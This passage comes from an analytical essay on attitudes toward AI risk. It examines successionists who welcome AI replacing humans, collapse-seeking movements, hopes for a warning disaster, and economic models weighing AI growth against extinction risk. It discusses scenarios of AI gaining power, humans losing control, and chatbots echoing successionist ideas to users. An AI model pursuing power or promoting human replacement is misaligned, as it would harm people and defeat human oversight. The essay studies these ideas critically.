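Field also ran a small experiment that could have distinguished between the two explanations. He randomly gave participants one of three warnings about technology, two of them about advanced AI, or a neutral article, and asked for their views before and after. The warnings had no clear effect, but they took only a few minutes to read, which is a poor substitute for knowing a field. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per article, so comparing two groups' final answers would reliably detect only a difference of about one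 point on the five-point scale.

In Field's survey, respondents who wanted advanced AI sooner also tended to have more confidence that people could control it. Those who wanted AI better than the best human scientists to be built soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built. This pattern fits Andreessen, who thinks the machines will keep working for people, but not Verdon and Bayeslord, who want the process to go faster even though they agree with many safety researchers that nobody can reliably control it. Field did not ask whether respondents would welcome a loss of control, so we can't tell from his survey how many experts would.

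## People who welcome collapse or the replacement of humans

Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humans as the dominant form of intelligence. Some prominent AI researchers hold this view and say openly that people should welcome machines that overtake them. Their aims are very different from those of two groups that critics often lump them with: people who want industrial society or the present political order to fall, and people who fear AI so much that they hope a limited disaster will frighten governments into regulating it. Successionists want AI development to continue even if AI replaces humans, while anti-technology writers want it to end.

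### Moravec, Faggella and the "worthy successor"

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of successionism in *Mind Children* (1988). He imagined a robot surgeon replacing a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time. If the patient notices no difference at any stage, Moravec argued, the mind in the machine is still the patient's. He also expected machines that had never been human to overtake people. He later wrote that this alarmed him less than it did others because he thought of the machines as "our progeny". Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes the hopes of Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil almost as a religion, in which technology frees people from a broken world and a mortal body.

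According to the physicist Max Tegmark, Google co-founder Larry Page told guests at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* repeats the story from a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, who called people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics".

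Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, thinks developers should aim for an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He has organised events around this idea. About 100 people came to his "Worthy Successor" symposium in a San Francisco mansion in 2025, according to a Wired report that the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted in part.

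He gave his reasons that September at a second symposium, held in New York and described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). He said that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch that carries its flame. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, why insist on keeping the old torch? A researcher from a major AI company told the Vox journalist that he could accept humans dying out because AI systems had learned from human writing, so in a sense the human spirit would live on.

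### Sutton's four premises

The most careful case comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He explained his argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and made the same four points in Shanghai in September 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025):

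1. Nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable. That is too strong even if each of his four premises is likely. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

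Sutton is right about disagreement, but that alone isn't enough to support his argument. Governments that agreed on little else signed a treaty in 1987 that phased out most of the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. AI is much harder to give up than those chemicals, and a permanent ban would have to hold everywhere, but a delay of ten or twenty years might need the cooperation of only a few governments.

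Sutton thinks people should be proud of moving from replication to design. Parents make intelligent children without understanding intelligence, he says, whereas people will understand the AIs they design. Recent progress has made superintelligence much easier to believe in, but it gives less support to his premise that researchers will understand intelligence. Developers train today's systems on huge amounts of data and can't fully explain how they work, so AI has so far been more like the children in his comparison.

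The premise about power is the weakest. Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Sutton in 2023 that there were "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* But human hunters probably helped to wipe out many large animals. Even so, intelligence alone doesn't bring power. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades without gaining control of any resources. To gain power, an AI would need goals of its own and some control over money, equipment or people. Companies may well build such systems, but succession would then result from their decisions, and people could decide differently.

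Sutton thinks succession is inevitable but accepts that some forms of it would be bad. He is optimistic for other reasons. He sees designed minds as the latest of four great stages of the universe, after dust, stars, and planets with life. He also thinks the current state of the world is "pretty bad", so he is open to change, and he warns that humans shouldn't feel entitled to the future just because we were here first.

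Patel replied that the Bolshevik Revolution was also change, and that he would want to know what kind of change this would be. He added that kinship isn't enough either, since nobody would hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were human. Sutton then agreed that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that nobody can stop the change, since it would then be involuntary for people who don't want it.

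In his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) also opposed centralized control of AI "based on fear/safety". He prefers a decentralized system in which people and machines with different goals cooperate for mutual benefit. He has said that very capable AIs might be treated more like citizens than tools, though he excluded systems such as self-driving cars. But people cooperate partly because they are roughly equal in strength and because courts enforce their agreements. If AIs end up with most of the power, as Sutton predicts, it's unclear why they would keep their agreements with us.

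### Consent, consciousness and what counts as a successor

Sutton compares AI to a child, and asked the Wall Street Journal whether a parent would want a button to turn off a misbehaving child. But children do not usually cause the deaths of the parents they succeed. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that most people want their own children to inherit the future, so succession would have to come by force or trickery. In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to people who would replace humans with AI, "I disagree, we could take a vote on that."

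A successionist can reply that nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution, and that no generation can veto what its descendants become. This is a reasonable defence of slow change in which people choose to have fewer children or to merge with machines, but it does not justify a takeover that kills people alive now. *Eigenism* (2026) warns of a case in between, in which economic forces could gradually erode human influence without violence. Each company might have a good reason to replace one more manager, but nobody would have agreed to the overall result.

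Faggella's torch argument fails if the successor feels nothing. The title of one episode of his podcast, The Trajectory, gives the astronomer Martin Rees's view that we should step aside if AIs are conscious. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were also distinct individuals and cared about art and philosophy. A machine built to make paperclips would study physics to make more of them, but it would have no reason to write music.

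Some philosophers think replacing humans could be right even if it is bad for us. Derek Shiller argued in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017) that if people could create artificial beings with much better lives, they should arrange for humanity to die out and leave them the planet. Doubt about whether such beings would be conscious doesn't necessarily defeat this argument. Suppose the resources that support one person could run 1,000 digital minds, each as happy as the person would be if it is conscious. Even with only a 1% chance that they feel anything, their expected total happiness is ten times the person's.

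But someone who cares only about the total happiness of the future also has a strong reason to wait and be extremely cautious about AI. If the future could last a billion years, taking a thousand years to find out whether machines are conscious would use up a millionth of it, while a mistake could ruin all of it. Nick Bostrom made a similar point in 2003.

*Eigenism* challenges the way minds are counted, using the Shapley value from game theory, which credits each member of a group with the average amount the group gains when that member joins. Suppose a community's worth depends only on how many kinds of mind it contains. One human and nine identical AIs make two kinds. The human gets a value of 1, and the nine copies share the other 1, so each gets one-ninth. A billion more copies would add nothing to the total. The trouble is that a person with an identical twin, or with no unusual qualities,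 would also count for less.

Successionists are often vague about what counts as a "successor". It could be a person with a brain implant, an AI with no human past, or Moravec's patient, and Sutton's conclusion covers the first two. Kulveit complains that successionists defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be good, then behave as if they had defended whatever kind is likely to happen. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* suggests testing continuity by whether the future civilization can still appreciate Shakespeare.

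The researcher at the New York symposium would presumably say AI passes, because it learned from human writing. But Sutton expects future AI to learn mainly from its own experience, so human writing might contribute very little to it.

Successionists can support safety measures. Faggella wants a successor that deserves the role, and a section of his conversation with the writer Robert Wright for the NonZero Newsletter (January 2026) is titled "Succession scenarios to avoid". Someone with his view has a good reason to support long and careful testing. Sutton's view, however, leads him to resist central control.

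### How common the view is

In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it. When Douthat asked again, Thiel said yes, and added that he wanted people to change radically and overcome death. An essay in the magazine Comment treats the hesitation as a sign of wider doubt among the people who build technology. One pause is weak evidence for this, especially since Thiel then answered yes.

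Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, argued in Tech Policy Press that pro-extinction views are common in Silicon Valley. Torres argues more broadly that many people who say they want humanity to survive count digital "posthumans" as humanity, so what they hope for could happen even if our species died out. By that definition, Thiel might count as pro-extinction despite his answer. The charge therefore depends partly on what people believe and partly on which beliefs should be called pro-extinction.

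In *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy*, Blaszczyk (2025) replied that he shares the worry but that pro-human language can be just as misleading. In a Paris speech that also argued for deregulation, Vice President JD Vance said AI would "never replace human beings." The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission used the phrase "human flourishing" 17 times in one conversation. Blaszczyk thinks politicians and lobbyists usually avoid the most offensive ideas and describe their policies in reassuring words. He is probably right about politics, but we can't infer from his answer what the people who build AI believe.

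There is very little evidence on how many people hold this view. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of the industry, told the Wall Street Journal that the number who think humans should get out of the way "is small", but that they hold influential positions. Vox calls it "not a fringe view" and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York event. But people can attend without agreeing. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came and argued that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him it was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

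Vox also counts Sam Altman's boast to e/acc's founder that "you cannot outaccelerate me" as support, but the boast is only evidence that Altman likes speed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) states that successionist ideas have gained momentum, but it cites the Vox article for this, so it isn't independent evidence.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wrote, without giving a source, that 5–10% of AI developers would accept AI replacing humans. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has given a similar figure from memory of his own conversations. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of people's arguments about AI risk, found six speakers who said AI would become a successor species. It lists this argument on the pessimistic side, so the speakers may well have been warning against succession.

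A decent survey would not be expensive. If 5% of 400 randomly chosen AI developers accepted succession, the true share would probably lie between 3% and 7%, as long as most of those chosen agreed to answer.

### Why the idea might spread

Kulveit's essay is about why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. He starts with AI workers who know the arguments that AI is dangerous but keep building it, and who are uncomfortable because they want to think of themselves as good people. They may also feel sad that machines will make them obsolete, or want to be on the winning side. Successionism helps with all of this, because people who believe it can see themselves as heroes with history on their side and expect the future to be good.

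Kulveit says arguments for replacing humans can draw on existing attitudes and language. Disgust at human cruelty makes our replacement seem less sad, and anti-racist language makes loyalty to humans sound like prejudice. He adds that chatbots now repeat softer versions of these ideas to users.

Some LessWrong commenters objected that the essay was a scientific-sounding way of calling opponents' beliefs convenient. One pointed out that a similar story could explain away worry about AI, since the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people enjoy feeling they have a secret, important insight. Kulveit answered that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he described, so its arguments probably don't explain its spread. But at least one philosopher, Shiller, has defended something close to it. Moravec published his book in 1988, when few people were worried about AI, so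 the discomfort can't explain where the idea came from.

Kulveit predicts that the pressure is strongest on people closest to the development of advanced AI. Researchers could test this by checking whether successionism is more common at the leading AI companies than among similar programmers elsewhere. But it would also be more common there if people who already liked the idea were more likely to apply for those jobs.

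*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* predicts that if people gradually lose power to AI, "it will probably feel fine", because their culture will have learned to call it moral progress. The title refers to a disaster in southern Africa in 1856–57, when tens of thousands starved after many Xhosa people killed their cattle and stopped planting. A young prophet had promised that the dead would then rise, with new herds and full grain stores, and the colonists would be driven out.

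### People who want the present order to fall

The best-known modern argument for bringing down industrial society comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. The political theorist Sean Fleming has traced Kaczynski's ideas to respectable sources, including the French critic of technology Jacques Ellul. Kaczynski argued that people need to pursue goals through their own efforts, that industrial society has to control them to function, and that nobody can reform it piece by piece because its parts depend on each other. He admitted that a collapse would cause great suffering, but he thought it should come soon because the system would grow and a later collapse would be worse.

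Some people welcome an early collapse because they calculate that it would prevent a later one. That calculation is badly wrong. Roughly half the world's people eat food that farmers could not grow without synthetic fertilizer, so an early collapse would certainly kill billions of people to prevent one that might never happen.

Most people who expect or want the end of industrial civilization are peaceful. The English writer Paul Kingsnorth co-founded the Dark Mountain Project in 2009 for writers who had stopped believing that civilization could be saved, and it doesn't try to hasten the end. Some environmentalists look forward to human extinction for nature's sake, according to a review in The New Atlantis of Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity*. Kirsch discusses them alongside transhumanists, who want to transform the species with technology. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*,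 calls this pairing a false symmetry. The two groups do want very different worlds, since these environmentalists want nature without people and transhumanists want minds that outlast human bodies.

The violent far right uses the word "accelerationism" in yet another sense. In 2021, the extremism researchers Brian Hughes and Cynthia Miller-Idriss described how its followers hope to cause a total collapse. These followers believe that attacks will provoke repression and revenge until ordinary people have to take sides, and that a white state can then replace the old order. This is a cleansing claim, and its prediction has failed repeatedly. In 2019, a gunman who used the term murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Within four weeks, New Zealand's parliament voted 119 to 1 for stricter gun laws.

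In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) connects these movements to recent attacks over AI. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, and the suspect had said that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams blames apocalyptic talk, including warnings from leaders of AI companies. But the suspect seems to have feared human extinction, whereas Kaczynski wanted industrial society to collapse. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. Almost none of those roughly 100 million adults are violent, so apocalyptic belief can't explain much of the violence by itself.

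### Hoping for a warning disaster

Russell has said in interviews that the head of a leading AI company told him a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because governments would then regulate AI. People who worry about AI sometimes talk about "warning shots" in a similar way, as events that could clear the way for regulation. They would rather have the rules without the disaster, but they think governments won't act until something goes badly wrong.

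Their view has some historical support. Reformers spent five years trying to get a stronger drug law through the US Congress. Then in 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, many of them children, and the law passed the following June. The economist Milton Friedman, who wanted less regulation, wrote that "only a crisis" produces real change, and that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas already available.

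The expected-value case for welcoming a smaller disaster depends on that disaster lowering the risk of a larger one. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and a disaster that killed 10,000 people would frighten governments into cutting this to 4%. With eight billion people alive, that cut would save 80 million lives in expectation. But if rival countries blamed each other and raced to build stronger systems for their own defence, the risk might rise to 6%, for an expected loss of 80 million lives.

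Crises often produce poor rules. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The legal scholar Roberta Romano found that some of its main requirements for companies were old proposals that most research suggested would not work. Other crises lead to very little action. In 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School, the US Senate rejected wider background checks for gun buyers. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet countries took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and the United States stayed out.

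A warning also has to be about the right danger. The 1937 poisoning showed that companies could sell medicines without testing them, which is the problem the drug law dealt with. If an AI system helped a criminal shut down a hospital, legislators might pass a good law on hospital security that did nothing about the risk of losing control of AI.

The same problem is worse for people who hope for a stock market crash. A crash would slow AI development for a while by cutting off money. Legislators would learn that investors had paid too much for data centres, but not whether the models were safe. A government facing a recession might also be more reluctant to put new burdens on the companies that survived.

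## Does the economic argument extend to the risks of AI?

People who cite creative destruction to defend rapid AI development usually want neither a collapse nor the replacement of humans. Their case comes from economic history, and they rarely spell out all of its steps. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Past technologies destroyed work but created more of it.
2. The gains lasted much longer than the losses.
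3. The people who lost out recovered, or the winners could have compensated them.
4. AI is a technology of the same kind.
5. People should therefore put up with the harm AI does, and governments should resist safety measures that would slow it down.

The claim that the gains lasted is the easiest part of the argument to accept. American output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). Few people would give up those gains to get the jobs of 1870 back.

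### Where new work comes from

Machines have been taking over people's tasks for more than two centuries without causing permanent mass unemployment. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain why, and how that could change. They treat production as a list of tasks that either people or machines perform. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which always lowers the share of income that goes to workers. New tasks that people do better than machines raise it again.

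Suppose an economy consists of 100 equally valuable tasks and people do 60 of them, so wages make up 60% of income. If machines take over ten of those tasks, the wage share falls to 50%. It returns to 60% if ten new tasks for people, such as repairing the machines, replace ten old ones that machines did. Even without new tasks, workers can gain if automation raises output enough. If output grows from 100 to 130, their 50% share is worth 65, up from 60, but if it grows only to 110, their share is worth 55.

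Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in the United States, over the three decades before their article, automation displaced workers faster than before, while new tasks appeared more slowly and productivity grew more slowly. So the claim that technology creates more work than it destroys describes most of the last two centuries better than it describes recent decades.

In an earlier article, "The Race between Man and Machine" (2018), the same two economists argued that automation partly corrects itself, because firms have more reason to invent tasks for people when machines push wages down. But this works only while people can do some things better or more cheaply than machines. A weaver could learn to repair looms because no loom could repair itself. If an AI system could learn each new task as soon as someone invented it, firms would have little reason to hire people for it, except where customers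 wanted a human or human labor was cheap enough. We can't predict from the history of looms whether AI will become that general.

### What losing a job costs

Evidence suggests that displaced workers recover much less well than the phrase "creative destruction" implies. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) combined workers' earnings histories with information about their employers. People who left struggling firms after a long time in their jobs lost an average of 25% of their annual earnings in the long term. Even those who found work at similar firms had large losses, so retraining for a new trade might not have helped much.

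Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to compare men who left an employer when it cut at least 30% of its workforce with similar men who kept their jobs. The men who left were 50 or younger and had worked there for at least three years. In the first year, they earned 39% less than the comparison group if they lost their jobs in a recession and 25% less if they lost them in an expansion. Ten to twenty years later, the gap was still 15–20% for the recession group and about 10% for the others.

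Over twenty years, with later losses counting for less, the men lost a total of 1.4 years of earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Earlier research that Davis and von Wachter review also links this kind of job loss to worse health, higher mortality and lower educational achievement among the workers' children.

These figures are for a harmful kind of layoff. American employers lay off about 9 million people in a typical quarter, and Davis and von Wachter think that many, perhaps most, of these layoffs cause little hardship. The figures may also somewhat overstate the losses, because the comparison group is men who stayed with their employers for the next two years and so had unusually secure jobs. The studies cover layoffs from every cause, so they are only a rough guide to the effects of automation.

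Could the winners pay for losses like these? Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI & Tech Brief* that Acemoglu, long a sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, thinks AI will probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. In the United States that would be about 16 million jobs, or 1.6 million a year, far fewer than the 36 million ordinary layoffs. But if all the displaced workers had been in their jobs for at least three years, they would be losing them at about 70% of the 2007–2009 rate for such workers, and the losses would continue for ten years.

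If each displaced worker earned 60,000 dollars a year and lost 1.4 years' pay, full compensation would cost about 134 billion dollars a year. That is less than half a percent of American output, so a country that AI was making richer could easily afford it. The cost would double in a weak labour market, and it could be much higher if AI made the same skills worthless everywhere at once.

The winners probably could compensate the losers, but this helps the losers only if the winners actually pay them. The Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* reports that societies often failed to help displaced workers in past transitions, and that economists now want to plan that help in advance.

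### AI and jobs so far

The best American evidence comes from payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Total employment at the firms they studied grew by about 6% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and even employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI grew by about 4%.

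Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do the work for them, while employment held steady or rose where AI mainly helps people do their own work.

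Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that these facts are descriptive and don't establish that AI caused the gap. Part of the gap opened before ChatGPT was released, and it is smaller after adjusting for education and in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) they argue that interest rates don't explain the unusually large fall in entry-level hiring well. AI probably caused part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

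The gap is mostly due to employers hiring fewer young people, rather than laying more of them off. That makes compensation harder. Aghion's proposed support for displaced workers while they retrain, for example, begins when someone loses a job. A graduate who never got one has no previous salary for the state to replace, and nobody can tell which applicants a firm would have hired without AI. Young people's losses may be smaller, because they can change direction more easily than a fifty-year-old steelworker, but there are not yet twenty years of earnings records to check this.

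Economists disagree about how AI will affect the number of jobs. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 economists, eight expected no net change, five a net loss and three a net gain, according to the web post *We Must Act Now – Warning on AI*. So far, AI's effects on employment look like those of an ordinary new technology that has hit one group hard.

### What the economists' letter asks for

Many economists accept the history but are unwilling to rely on it. "We Must Act Now", the call for new policies and institutions that Acemoglu signed, came out on 13 July 2026 with more than 200 signatories. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists 16 Nobel laureates among them, though some press reports say 15. Two days later the call had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories included Paul Krugman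 on the left and Tyler Cowen and the historian Niall Ferguson on the right.

The three-paragraph statement says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that the resulting change could displace workers on a large scale but also raise living standards. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of this change and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people. It doesn't name any law, and it doesn't call for a pause in AI development or for approval before models are released. Axios attributes the statement's broad support partly to this vagueness. The statement is mainly about transition risk and doesn't mention human extinction.

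Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, gave the best reason to doubt that AI is like earlier technologies. Steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, he said, while AI may give them only a few years. Speed matters because people often adjust by retiring from a shrinking occupation while their children enter a different one. If an occupation shrinks by half over 40 years, retirement can account for nearly all of the decline. If it shrinks by half in five, most of the workers who leave will have to do so in the middle of their careers. Korinek was on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, so he had inside knowledge of AI and ties to a company that profits when people think AI is powerful.

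John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. But after boiler explosions on steamboats had killed hundreds of people, the US Congress required inspections in 1838 and passed a stronger law in 1852, and steam power kept spreading. Cochrane could fairly answer that Congress acted after the explosions, when it knew what the danger was. Regulating after an accident is often sensible, as long as enough people survive to learn from it.

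### When nobody is left to compensate

Economists often judge a change by asking whether the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. A factory that ruins a hundred weavers can pass this test because the owners are still there to pay and the weavers are still there to be paid. Human extinction would leave no one to pay or be paid. If humans permanently lost control to AI, some might survive, but they could no longer make anyone compensate them.

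An irreversible loss also undermines the claim that gains outlast losses. The gains from the Industrial Revolution look so large because it harmed one or two generations and benefited all the later ones. If AI killed everyone, the loss would extend to all later generations, because they would never exist.

No past technology has ended civilization, but this is only weak evidence that the next one is safe, because if one had, nobody would be here to study the economic record. It is not evidence that AI is dangerous either. The case for that depends on how AI systems behave and how well people can control them.

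Irreversibility also gives people a reason to wait when they are unsure. A government that delays a technology can still adopt it next year, but it may be unable to undo the harm if it adopts the technology now. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed in a 2023 paper that when a technology's harms are partly irreversible, adopting it later can be best.

### Jones's trade between growth and extinction

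Waiting also means going without AI's benefits, and Jones built a model to weigh those benefits against the risk. A planner decides how many years to run a very powerful AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everybody. Jones says that the 1% is "completely made up" and uses it to show how the answer depends on people's values.

The planner should keep running the AI as long as another year of growth is worth more than the risk. To compare them, Jones uses the value people place on their own lives. Studies of what Americans will pay for safety imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption. A 1% chance of death is therefore about as bad as losing 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption. The growth is worth 10%, so the planner starts the AI.

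As people get richer, each further gain in consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Call the value of a year of life *v*, measured in years of consumption. The planner should stop when

$$1\% \times v = 10\%, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = 10.$$

How soon *v* rises from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility. Jones measures this curvature with *γ* (gamma). When *γ* = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. When *γ* = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

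With *γ* = 1, *v* equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, taking today's consumption as 1. For *v* to reach 10, consumption must rise to *e*⁴, or about 55 times today's level. At 10% growth a year that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving 40 years of this risk is *e*^(−0.4), or 67%. The planner therefore accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption.

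With *γ* = 2, *v* equals 7 times consumption, minus 1. It reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7 (about 1.57) times today's level. The planner stops after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it costs 12% of consumption from the start. That is more than the growth is worth, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever the curvature. Experts disagree about the risk by much more than a factor of two, so we can't use the model to decide how long to run a real AI.

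In a second version, the risk comes all at once, when people adopt the AI. Jones calculated the largest risk worth taking if the alternative is never adopting it and having the economy grow by 2% a year. He also considered an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite, and one that halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
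|---|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* = 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7% risk because welfare has an upper limit. On the scale Jones uses, where death counts as zero, an average American's welfare is 6 today and cannot rise above 7, however much they consume. If incomes would otherwise stand still, risking 6 to gain 1 would be worthwhile up to a risk of one in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, which lowers the acceptable risk to 7%.

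Longer life changes the answer because this ceiling doesn't apply to it. When *γ* = 2, even infinite consumption raises welfare by only a sixth, from 6 to 7. Halving the death rate raises it by about a third, even though Jones gives later years less weight. He notes that lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units", since both change the chance of dying. The strongest economic reason to accept danger from AI is therefore medical progress. Growth, which defenders of creative destruction usually cite, is a much weaker reason.

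In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations can make the planner more or less cautious about AI, depending on whether AI improves medicine. With *γ* = 2, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to about 3% if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because so many future people would live longer. That result is a reason to be suspicious of the model, in which the planner's only alternative is to do without AI for ever. Someone who valued the far future that much would want to spend a few decades making the AI safer first.

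Jones acknowledges that he left out safety research and the option of waiting for it. Tom Houlden added both in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024). In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and in the corrected version, a pause is best in some cases. Jones also treats the death of 10% of people as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Many people think extinction is worse because it also ends everything people hoped would outlive them, so their limits on acceptable risk would be lower than his.

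### The people who die while others wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the strongest case that delaying AI would lead to more deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from age and disease, and an AI much more capable than humans might be able to cure nearly all disease and aging. Bostrom compares building it to a risky operation for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Marc Andreessen had claimed in his manifesto that slowing AI causes deaths, but Bostrom also counts the deaths that moving quickly could cause.

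He assumes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average, and that AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives people longer lives on average unless it has more than a 97% chance of killing everyone. If AI adds only 20 years, the limit is still 33%.

Few people propose never building advanced AI, so Bostrom then asks how long to wait if researchers keep making it safer. These are some of his answers when he gives future years the same weight as present ones.

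| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 4 years | 4.6 years |

The yearly fall is relative, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk down to 18%.

These waits are probably too short, because Bostrom gives people a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year before the launch. That gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, less than 1% of the world's population, because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now.

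The difference matters when the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Delaying launch by a year then cuts the risk by 2 percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so about 2% of people die because of the delay, which roughly cancels out the gain. At the real death rate, only about 0.6% do. That rate would rise as people alive today aged, but waiting several years would still be better for them than waiting eight months.

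Bostrom's other reason for speed is that life after the launch might be much better as well as longer. If it is twice as good, and people prefer good things sooner, his model favours launching immediately at a 20% risk. This argument is more about impatience than death, and it is harder to use against a safety measure.

The calculation also covers only people alive today. Bostrom's 2003 argument for long delays counted future generations too, and he still says a full answer would have to include them. On that longer view, the case for delay depends partly on other dangers. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to lower the total risk of extinction if AI is more dangerous than everything else combined. If other threats, such as engineered diseases, are worse, a safe AI that could defend against them would be worth having sooner.

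The old, the sick and the poor would gain most from faster AI development, while a healthy child could wait. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores consent. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of extinction in return for a thousand years of life, and that nobody should launch an AI that carries such a risk without the support of a solid majority of the world's population. A terminally ill patient might answer that a majority that votes for delay also makes a decision about her life without her consent. But a patient who accepts surgery, unlike someone who launches such an AI, doesn't force the risk on anyone else.

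Bostrom's argument gives governments reason to accept some safety measures. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly until very capable AI exists and then pausing for some months or a few years before wide use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers could learn most during the pause because they would have the real system to study. He also finds that people do better if they launch when tests go well and wait when tests go badly.

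He does warn that a pause could backfire by coming too early, driving the work into military programmes, or letting computing power build up until progress resumed dangerously fast. These are good objections to a badly designed pause, but much weaker objections to testing a finished system.

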